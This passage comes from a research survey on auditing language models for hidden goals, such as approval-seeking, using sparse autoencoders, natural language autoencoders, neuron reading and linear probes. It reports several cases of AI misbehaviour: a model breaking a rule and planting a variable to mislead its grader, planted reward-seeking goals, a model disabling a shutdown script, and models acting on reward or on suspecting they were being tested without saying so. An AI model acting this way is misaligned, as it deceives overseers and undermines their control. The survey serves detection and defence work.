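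They also list reasons why this was an easy audit. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, had prompts that produced it and could grade it automatically. The fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the change they were looking for was probably one of the largest in the model. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and the three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. But an auditor who doesn't know what behaviour to look for can't run the steering test as they did. An approval-seeking model would be harder to audit in all these respects, since long reinforcement learning changes many things at once and the model's answers might look excellent.

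*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to four other models with public weights. Steering with single latents made aligned models misbehave in up to 62 percent of cases and brought misaligned ones nearly back to normal. A search of a million web documents for the likely origin of these latents retrieved stories about villains and domination.

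A direction found by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning might describe the change without having caused it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by identifying a group of persona directions before any fine-tuning. If a group of directions is the right unit for identifying a disposition, an auditor could recognize the disposition without knowing how to divide the group correctly into latents.

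An auditor can find some leads without a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model and used the differences to help an auditor find hidden behaviours. They argue that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed, despite cases like a neuron that responded to both academic citations and Korean text. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

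### Turning activations into sentences

A list of latents and neurons can suggest that approval and graders matter, but it doesn't show who approves of whom. A sentence can state that relationship. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which describes an activation vector in ordinary text and then tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone.

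An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the language model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation vector in place of one token of its prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* reads those paragraphs and produces a vector. It uses only the model's layers up to the one that the original vector came from. The two parts train together to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\mathbf{x})}\Big[\lVert \mathbf{x} - R(z) \rVert^2\Big],$$

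where **x** is the activation vector, *V* the verbalizer, *R* the reconstructor and *z* the text that passes between them. This is the reconstruction error of an SAE, with a text of fewer than 500 tokens in place of a short list of active latents.

At each training step, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same vector. The reconstructor learns to turn them into vectors closer to the original, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement to prefer the descriptions that gave the smallest error. Untrained copies would produce nonsense because the model has never received its own middle-layer vectors as input, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by another Claude model. After this initial training, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations. Joint training raised this to between 60 and 80 percent.

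The loss doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so a private code that only the reconstructor could decode would score just as well. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. The finished NLAs don't seem to rely on such a code, because reconstruction got only slightly worse when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French. A separate penalty for drifting too far from the initial writing style helps keep the text readable.

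One example involves a goal close to that of the approval-seeking model. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable to its code declaring that it had not. Its written output did not explain why. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it. They specified who was misleading whom, whereas latents for "grader", "macro" and "trick" could also fire on a model that suspected the grader of a trick. However, this evidence is an interpretation of a single transcript.

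Another experiment tested whether such descriptions match something that affects behaviour. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 in its instructions that a reward function gave points for even numbers. A user then asked for a random odd number. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward, but NLA descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these descriptions, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations at one token. The model then chose odd numbers much more often than it did with a random change of the same kind.

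The result suggests that the description captured a belief that influenced the answer. It is less clear that the sentence's structure mattered, because the edit swapped one concept for another, and a pair of ordinary directions for "reward" and "penalty" might do the same. A stricter test would keep the words but swap the roles, changing "the grader approves of the model" to "the model approves of the grader". The behaviour was also fragile, since it changed with the size of the reward and did not appear in the public version of the model.

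### Errors in the sentences

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The researchers call such errors *confabulations*. The rate of these errors stayed roughly the same throughout training. Most false claims were still related to the passage, and claims about its general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations.

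True claims were also more likely than false ones to appear in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect varied too much to be a reliable check on any single claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes and don't trust individual details.

This advice creates a difficulty for combined goals. "The model is thinking about grading" is a theme, while "the model wants the grader's approval and not the user's" is a detail. Unlike a list of latents, a sentence states how the parts are related, and that relation may be among the less reliable things in the sentence. The study measured errors only in claims about the input text, which researchers can check, so the error rate for claims about a model's aims is unknown.

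The verbalizer might also invent relations. It is a full language model, and the researchers acknowledge that it could infer things the activation does not contain. Given a vector that contains only "approval" and "grader", it could write the most natural sentence connecting them. The loss would discourage this only if the invented relation made the reconstruction less accurate. An SAE is much less able to invent a relation, because its encoder and decoder are simple operations on the vector.

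No one can observe a model's beliefs directly, so the researchers looked for changes in the NLA's descriptions that should follow a change in one belief, that the model is being tested. The descriptions mentioned testing more often on safety and ability tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. Steering the model toward or away from the idea of a test raised or lowered these mentions accordingly. On 10 of 16 tests, the descriptions showed signs of this belief in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

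The NLA also missed things. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected the model's suspicion that it was being tested less often than the model expressed that suspicion in writing. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even the descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion left it out. An auditor therefore can't treat a goal's absence from the descriptions as evidence that the model lacks it.

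A lead can still be useful despite these errors if researchers can check it by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the model's answer, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated English prompt with an answer left in its original language, and they looked for such examples and found them. The explanation rests on the training data, so it no longer depends on whether each description was accurate.

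### The planted goal again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave NLAs to the agents auditing the reward-seeking model. In a typical successful run, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe where it didn't belong, then read the descriptions of the activations behind the answer. Some of the descriptions identified the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The agent then knew how the model's habits were connected, which the SAE trained on the same general text had not shown. Agents with NLAs could succeed without searching any training data.

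A summary on the website Noqta puts the method's success rate at 12 to 15 percent, compared with under 3 percent for other tools. On those figures, the method is a clear improvement, but a single run still usually fails.

The NLA's training text did not include the fictional Oxford paper. But its verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on documents about that paper, and some descriptions mentioned the Oxford study by name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLA training drew out knowledge the model already had. Some of the goal's structure may therefore have come from the invented documents through the verbalizer's weights. This is not a problem for an auditor when the documents are accurate, but a goal that the model's training documents never described might be harder to put into words.

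The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA read activations from just before the middle of the network. When the researchers trained one on a layer two thirds of the way through, its descriptions often mentioned particular biases but never reward models, so an auditor who used only that layer would again have seen a collection of habits instead of one goal. NLAs also did little to help the agents discover more habits.

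Compute limits how widely an auditor can search. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, and the researchers consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. SAEs and probes need so little compute that developers might run them throughout training. An auditor could use them to choose which passages the NLA describes, but errors in a dictionary would then still affect which passages are chosen.

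### Why two teams changed their priorities

Two leading interpretability teams have moved toward work that resembles this search for leads. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had turned from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks to working on problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. Nanda and colleagues argue that the field has achieved its practical successes with a very incomplete understanding of these networks, and that complete understanding still seems far away. They now judge a method by whether it helps with a concrete task.

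The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and learned to build ones with lower error at a given sparsity, but could not say what a given amount of error meant for understanding a model. It concluded that SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, and counts the extraction of a hidden goal among their successes. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team thinks they do better to build a data set for it. The team cut back its work on SAEs because the benefits did not seem to justify the effort the field was devoting to them, but it still welcomes research that tests SAEs on audits.

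Nanda and colleagues also describe a case in which simple methods ruled out an apparent goal, with no need to examine the model's activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through mathematics problems and learned that it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown, which looked like a desire to keep running. The team read the reasoning it wrote before acting and found that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems, it always complied.

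That approach depends on models writing down their reasoning. Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives as one reason that written reasoning is becoming a weaker source of information. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than a predecessor's. Developers have more need of tools that inspect a model's activations when the model writes down less of its reasoning.

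Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but it now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey also points to a growing need to investigate misbehaviour after it happens, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Such investigations often depend on the model's reasoning when it acted.

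These reasons would hold even if a perfect dictionary were possible but would take years to build. The two changes are therefore evidence of what experienced researchers expect to be useful soon, not that the right parts don't exist. Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out that more ambitious work will succeed. One reader of their post objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity about how things work, and that asking for a path to impact steers researchers away from such discoveries. The team had conceded in the post that this might be true, but expected curiosity-driven work to remain popular.

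### Goals that nobody planted

When experimenters plant a goal for an audit, they know there is something to find and can tell the auditor when the search is over. A real model might have no hidden goal, or several. Discovering that a model seeks its graders' approval doesn't show whether it also has a goal that concerns its developers. A search for leads can't rule out further goals, though a complete inventory could in principle.

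Repeated failure to find a hidden goal is some evidence that the model doesn't have one, but less than it may seem. Suppose an auditor thinks a hidden goal is as likely as not, and that each run would find an existing goal 13 percent of the time, in line with the reported figures for NLAs. If the goal exists, there is about a 25 percent chance that ten runs would all miss it. After ten failures, the auditor's estimate that the model has a hidden goal should therefore fall from 50 to about 20 percent. This assumes that the runs are independent and that the goal is as easy to find as the planted one. The planted goal was described in documents and came with 47 strange habits, so a goal without these clues would probably be harder to find.

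False alarms are a separate problem. Success on a model with a planted goal doesn't show how often the same auditor would report a hidden goal in a model without one. NLAs make this more pressing because they can fluently describe things that aren't there. Nanda and colleagues also warn that deliberately altered models are so artificial that researchers may end up studying their quirks. The planted goal left traces in invented documents and dozens of trained habits, and an auditor who learns to look for such traces may be poorly prepared for a goal that doesn't leave them.

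## Two questions on which the views divide

Researchers accept most of the measurements described so far, but they disagree about what causes splitting, absorption and composition and whether they matter. These might be faults of the dictionary, or accurate descriptions of a model whose concepts differ from the ones researchers expected. Even if the dictionary is at fault, an auditor with a better one might reach the same conclusion about a model's safety.

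### Which latents can coexist

The earlier proof that absorption lowers the loss covers only one family of SAEs. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derived a more general rule for which latents can coexist at a local optimum, a solution that no small change can improve.

In the earlier example, high scores from graders always count as approval, so the approval latent is always on when the high-score latent is. Training can therefore lower the sparsity penalty by moving part of the approval latent's contribution into the high-score latent and reducing the approval latent's strength on those inputs. If high scores sometimes occurred without approval, the approval latent would need a negative strength in those cases to keep the reconstruction exact, which an SAE doesn't allow.

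Dorrell's rule therefore concerns the inputs on which a latent is off. Take two latents A and B whose decoder directions are at an angle θ, and rescale B's strength so that it averages zero and equals −1 when B is off:

$$g_B = \frac{f_B}{\operatorname{avg}(f_B)} - 1$$

At a local optimum, −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values that *g*_B takes while A is off. Suppose that approval is present on 25 percent of inputs and high scores on 5 percent, as in the earlier example, and that every feature has strength 1 when present:

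| Latent that is off (A) | Other latent (B) | Values of *g*_B while A is off | Angles allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Code, on 20% of inputs, independent of approval | −1 and 4 | Any |
| Approval | High score from a grader | −1 only | Only identical directions |
| Approval except high scores | High score from a grader | −1 and 19 | Any |

Roughly, two latents can stay separate if each still varies while the other is off. "Approval" and "code" meet this condition, but a parent and its child don't, because the child is never on while the parent is off. With more than two latents, the cosines must together lie inside the *convex hull* of the rescaled strengths, which is the shape that a tight wrapping around those points would enclose.

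The last row shows absorption. Once the approval latent stops firing on high scores, the two latents are mutually exclusive, and the pair passes. Splitting "approval" into one latent for each kind of approval has the same effect. Dorrell describes absorption as splitting in which one category is "none of the other specific categories".

A pair must pass the rule to be safe from absorption, but passing doesn't guarantee safety. In one of the earlier toy experiments, the child occurred without the parent 5 percent of the time. That pair passes, but the SAE still showed partial absorption.

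The same theory predicts hedging when a child feature has no latent of its own. If the dictionary has no latent for "high score from a grader", an optimal "approval" latent must include some of that feature's direction, even when the two features' directions are at right angles.

### Wider dictionaries and constant goals

The rule allows separate latents for "blue" and "square", since each varies while the other is off, but a wider dictionary can still achieve a lower loss. In Dorrell's version of the loss, the penalty has weight 2λ. Suppose a new latent fires on a single input with a small strength ε, in the direction of that input's remaining error. It lowers the squared error by about 2ε times the length of that error and adds 2λε to the penalty. Adding such a latent therefore lowers the loss whenever some input has an error longer than λ.

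If we ignore the offset, the sparsity penalty makes an SAE reconstruct the "blue" and "square" parts of a blue square each slightly too weakly, by λ. These two shortfalls are at right angles, so their combined length is √2 λ, or about 1.41λ, and adding a latent for the combination lowers the loss. A single latent for "blue square" leaves an error of exactly λ, so adding another brings no further gain.

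How far splitting continues depends on how many *rays*, or half-lines from the SAE's constant offset, are needed to reach all the data. Blue squares in which the two features always have the same relative strength lie on one ray and need one latent. If the relative strength varies continuously, there are infinitely many rays, and an SAE could keep splitting until it had a latent for every input. This supports the commenter on Till's post who expected that outcome.

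The theory has another, untested consequence for goals. Dorrell solved the case of a single quantity that varies along one direction. If the quantity sits at one extreme on more than half of the inputs, the best SAE can put that extreme into its constant offset and use one latent for departures from it. Suppose an auditor trains an SAE only on transcripts of graded work, and the goal is active at full strength on 80 percent of the inputs. With the goal in the offset, a latent has to fire on only 20 percent of inputs instead of 80. That latent would fire when the goal was absent, so the active latents would usually show no sign of the goal. An auditor should therefore include text on which the goal is inactive, or examine the offset as well as the latents.

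Dorrell checked the rule on an SAE for GPT-2 Small. On the kind of web text used to train it, none of about 14 million pairs of latents broke the rule. Some pairs broke it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent for French loan words fired so widely on French text that it fired whenever a latent for "as" or "like" did.

An auditor could use this test as a low-effort warning that a dictionary doesn't suit the transcripts under study. But the auditor learns little about the model's own features when a dictionary passes. If the model represents approval and high scores as parent and child, an optimal dictionary will still break up the pair. Dorrell therefore thinks splitting is probably not evidence that a network lacks hierarchies. This fits the optimists' view that the training objective causes much of the problem, and it weakens one argument for the view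 that there is no correct set of parts.

The analysis ignores the encoder, which adds its own errors, and the check covered only pairs and sets of up to 100 latents. Matryoshka SAEs minimize a different loss, so the rule doesn't directly apply to them.

### When the feature list is wrong

The researchers' list of features can also be wrong, so a dictionary can disagree with it and still describe the model correctly, as critics of the toy experiment on coloured shapes pointed out. Scoring a dictionary against first letters measures how well it matches a concept the experimenter chose, but Gemma might store spelling word by word instead.

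The approval-seeking model could represent approval and graders separately or as one combined feature. Its pretraining text would have included approval without graders and graders without approval, which favours separate features. In reinforcement learning, however, approval always came from graders, so training didn't reward separating them, and the model might have developed a single feature for approval from graders. A composed latent would then be correct, and an auditor who split it into "approval" and "grader" would introduce an error. The auditor might predict that the model would also seek approval from users, even though the feature that drives its behaviour doesn't respond to them.

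An auditor could investigate this without a dictionary by averaging the model's activations over four kinds of text. Let the first subscript show whether someone approves of the work and the second whether a grader is present:

$$\boldsymbol{\Delta} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{11} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{10} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{01} + \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{00}$$

If the model simply adds a direction for approval to a direction for graders, everything cancels and **Δ** is zero. If it has a further direction for the combination, **Δ** is that direction. A nonzero result could also be a side effect of the network's nonlinear steps, so the auditor would need to check what the model uses:

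| Direction removed during graded work | If the model uses separate parts | If it uses one combined feature |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, estimated from text without graders | Behaviour changes | Behaviour stays the same |
| **Δ** | Behaviour stays the same | Behaviour changes |

If both removals change the behaviour, the model uses the general concept and the combination, and a complete dictionary needs latents for both.

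Adding directions is a less reliable test than removing them. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of vectors that each steered a language model toward a different task but, when added together, steered it toward a third, unrelated task. So adding an "approval" direction to a "grader" direction might not produce the behaviour of a model that wants approval from graders. The result shows that such failures are possible, but because Hewitt optimized the vectors to have this effect, it doesn't show that they are common.

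### The argument for reading neurons directly

Dictionaries became popular because individual neurons seemed unreadable, and superposition was the leading explanation. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that this explanation was mostly a mistake. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, and helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition.

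Some of that early evidence came from InceptionV1, a model that classifies images. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with the same size and training data but a more modern network design, and reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. Versions spanning a 300-fold range in size were also broadly readable. A small version might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

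This resembles feature splitting, but it happens in the network itself. If models divide concepts more finely when they have more capacity, some of the narrow latents in a wide dictionary may match real divisions in the model.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that researchers first used to illustrate superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, as if the network were storing the feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the required structure.

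For language models, Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that count each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, as two *poles*. About 90 percent of poles had one main job, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. These figures depend on the minimum activation the auditor counts and on what qualifies as one job.

The essay attributes most apparent mixtures to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron's role grows from its original one during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to unrelated things.

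A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested similar claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, though some had several distinct roles.

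Written descriptions of the neurons were 95 percent accurate at distinguishing passages that would activate them from random text. This test has the same weakness as the label tests for SAEs, because random text seldom includes the unusual cases in which a description fails, such as when a neuron for Colorado has a rare second role related to tornadoes.

Other recent work also supports using neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs when tracing how a language model computes its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the model's output instead of only what activates them. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in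 Llama 3.1 8B activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, which look unrelated, but it adds the name "John" in both cases.

### Replies to the argument

The strongest numerical reply concerns how many neurons a reader would need. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token, counted across all layers. Even if each of those neurons is readable by itself, an auditor could hardly piece together a goal from so many.

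The same researchers also found that part of the apparent order may come from how mixture-of-experts models sort tokens. In two such models, neurons looked selective when measured only on the tokens sent to their expert, but almost as selective when measured on tokens grouped by a simple clustering method. The researchers have not yet run this check on Goodfire's model or tested the claim that 90 percent of poles have one main function.

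Another reply is that activations in the residual stream may still need a dictionary even if MLP neurons are readable without one. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little superposition in the neurons, partly because the interference would make computation too noisy. Linsefors does expect something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater. Many of the SAEs discussed here read from the residual stream, including those that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude.

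*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains why unreadable neurons are also weak evidence for superposition. A network could give every feature its own direction, at right angles to all the others, without aligning any of them with a neuron. Each neuron would then respond to several features without any superposition. So Cammarata could be right that researchers misdiagnosed the cause, even where neurons remain hard to read.

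Compression between layers would still make connections hard to read. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), published before Cammarata's essay, assumes that superposition is real. It notes that even with a perfect list of features, the model's weights can link features that never interact in practice. An auditor who found a strong connection between "grader" and "approval" would have to check that the model uses it before treating it as part of a goal.

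Readable neurons would give an auditor units that belong to the model, so a disagreement between two dictionaries would matter less. But the auditor still could not count on finding a goal in a single neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that getting a model to misstate a fact usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent related concepts, and a goal might be distributed in the same way. The average loss could also be misleading. A model might seek approval on only a small share of tokens, and the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed could be important there even if removing them barely changed the loss on ordinary text.

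### Testing where the errors come from

A decisive experiment would need a model whose internal features researchers already know. Researchers can't establish those features from behaviour alone, because a model whose only goal is graders' approval could behave the same way whether it stores "approval" and "grader" separately and combines them just before acting, or stores only the combination.

Researchers could build both versions by setting the weights of a small model themselves, then train dictionaries of several widths and seeds on each. The text would have to include approval without graders and graders without approval, because otherwise an SAE would have no way to distinguish the two models. The possible results have clear meanings:

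- If the dictionaries find separate latents in one model and a combined latent in the other, they are describing the models.
- If they find the same combined latent in both, the combination comes from the dictionary.
- If the answer changes with width or seed while the model stays fixed, a single dictionary can't settle how the model represents its goal.

Dorrell's theory suggests that wide standard SAEs would often give the second result, because they benefit from learning combinations even when the model doesn't use them. A Matryoshka SAE might do better.

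Hand-built models are much simpler than real ones, so the next step would be to train a larger model to have a known combined goal. Researchers could use the removal tests to find which directions the model relies on, then compare the dictionaries against them. The comparison should include dictionaries with nearly random directions, because Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points can score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common measures. A good score alone would therefore not show that a dictionary had captured the goal.

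### Harmful requests in an unfamiliar form

Whatever their cause, the errors matter to safety only if they lead someone to the wrong conclusion. The closest available test is a comparison by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in which about 20 latents together detected harmful requests less reliably than a linear probe did when the jailbreaks were new.

The 4,046 training examples included harmless instructions and harmful requests from a safety benchmark. The researchers added four jailbreaks to harmful requests, and wrapped some harmful text in harmless tasks, such as counting its words. The 3,850 unfamiliar test examples used other collections of requests, two new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as finding synonyms for the key words.

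The researchers scored each detector by its *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar examples and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected the latents to do better than the probe on unfamiliar examples, because a few meaningful latents seemed less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

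Because of the gap between the two methods, a developer who relied on the latents would have more reason to think a new jailbreak was harmless than one who used the probe. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE latents at detecting deceptive behaviour, which is closer to a hidden goal.

The latents did help the researchers prepare the data. One that seemed to detect question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and other differences in format before training their detectors. Otherwise, the probe might have learned the wrong pattern too, so the comparison somewhat understates what the SAE contributed.

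### A comparison on 113 tasks

A single task might happen to suit probes, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence implies another. Their main tests used Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them.

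The study tested whether SAEs would help a researcher who already had other methods. For each task, a simulated researcher chose whichever method did best on validation data, and the study then evaluated that method on separate test data. It did this once with only the standard methods available and once with SAE latents as well. With plenty of balanced data, the simulated researcher chose latents on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score was slightly lower than with the standard methods alone.

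The study also covered four harder conditions:

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result for SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Unbalanced data | 5 to 95 percent of examples in the positive class | No meaningful average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels corrupted | No meaningful average gain |
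| Changed inputs | Eight tasks with altered names, languages or styles | Often worse than a linear probe |

The result depended on how strong the comparison method was. On 60 of the tasks, detectors that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text beat a probe on the last token 19.6 percent of the time. When the researchers added to the comparison a probe that learned which tokens to attend to, the figure fell to 8.7 percent. An SAE can therefore seem more useful than it is if researchers put less effort into the alternatives.

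One task, detecting the phrase "living room", resembles the problem of a split goal. A single latent did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. An approval latent trained mostly on text about human teachers might likewise miss approval from an automated grader. The study doesn't show whether the dictionary had another latent for the French phrase, which would make this a case of splitting, or had none, which would mean the concept was missing.

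Labels caused errors too. The best single latent for recognizing places in Italy was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor reading a list of labels would have overlooked it. Training the dictionary better would not fix that mistake.

Single latents sometimes had an advantage over linear probes. Three language models voted on 1,000 sentences from a set labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and their vote disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, one latent that fired on ungrammatical text did better than a linear probe trained on the faulty labels. Such a latent could help an auditor whose examples of approval-seeking include mistakes, but a probe had also been able to reveal the faulty labels.

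### Separating lost information from misplaced information

A poor detector doesn't show which error caused the trouble. Splitting and absorption move information to other latents, while poor reconstruction removes it from the dictionary's output altogether. Comparing several detectors can separate the two:

1. If several latents do much better than one, the information was spread among latents. The dictionary may have split or absorbed a concept, or the model may never have had a single feature for it.
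2. If a probe on the SAE's full reconstruction does better than a few latents, useful information remained in latents that the detector didn't use.
3. If a probe on the original activations does better than a probe on the reconstruction, the SAE lost or distorted something.

Smith and colleagues ran the last comparison. Replacing the activations with the reconstruction lowered the probe's score by 0.0018 on familiar test examples but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar examples, the probe went from misranking about one pair of harmful and harmless requests in a thousand to about one in twenty. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced the drop on unfamiliar examples to 0.039.

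Pure absorption and splitting can't explain that loss, but they could contribute to the gap between a few latents and the full reconstruction. Smith and colleagues could not determine how much they contribute, partly because the detector might also have chosen latents that follow accidental patterns. Their results therefore show harm from dictionaries in general more clearly than harm from absorption.

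Kantamneni and colleagues' other results also suggest that absorption isn't the main cause when a detector can use many latents. Dictionary width made little difference to their detectors, although absorption usually gets worse with width. They also compared eight types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, including Matryoshka SAEs, and found no statistically significant improvement from the newer types under standard conditions. If absorption had caused most of the shortfall, a design that greatly reduces it should have helped more. But a detector with 16 or 128 latents can include both a general latent and the ones that absorbed its missing cases, so these tests are weaker evidence about how absorption affects someone who reads latents one at a time.

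*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* acknowledges that better average reconstruction might not help much either. Suppose the direction for harmful intent accounts for 0.1 percent of the variance in a model's activations. An SAE that discarded it would lose only 0.1 percentage points of explained variance, which is too little to notice in a summary score but could ruin a safety test.

The probe's nearly perfect score for harmful intent may not carry over to a combined goal, since linear probes also failed on new combinations of concepts in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' artificial data. All these comparisons also use labels for the concept being detected. An auditor who has such labels can use a probe, so the dictionary's errors needn't affect the conclusion, but without labels a missing or misleading latent could determine which goals the auditor considers. The audits of planted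 goals are closer to auditing without labels, but they did not measure how much each kind of dictionary error affected the verdict.

### Testing whether the errors change a verdict

A direct test would vary the errors and record what auditors conclude. Researchers could train one group of models to seek anyone's approval, another to seek only graders' approval and a third with no such goal, using tasks on which all three usually behave alike. Auditors who didn't know which kind of model they had would then report its goal and decide whether it was safe to deploy where nobody grades it.

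Each auditor would receive one of four dictionaries, with high or low absorption and good or poor reconstruction. Researchers can already compare high and low absorption, because C²R reduces absorption without worsening reconstruction. If auditors with low-absorption dictionaries identified the goal more often, absorption would matter to safety readings. If only better reconstruction helped, the priority would be to recover lost information. If neither helped, auditors could tolerate absorption and poor reconstruction, at least for goals of this kind.

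AI agents could act as the auditors, which would make enough trials feasible. Each group would need roughly 90 independent audits to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 50 to 70 percent in correct verdicts. Repeated audits of one model aren't independent, so the researchers would need to train many models with each goal. They would also need several widths and seeds for each type of dictionary, because a difference between two dictionaries could come from chance variation in training rather than absorption.
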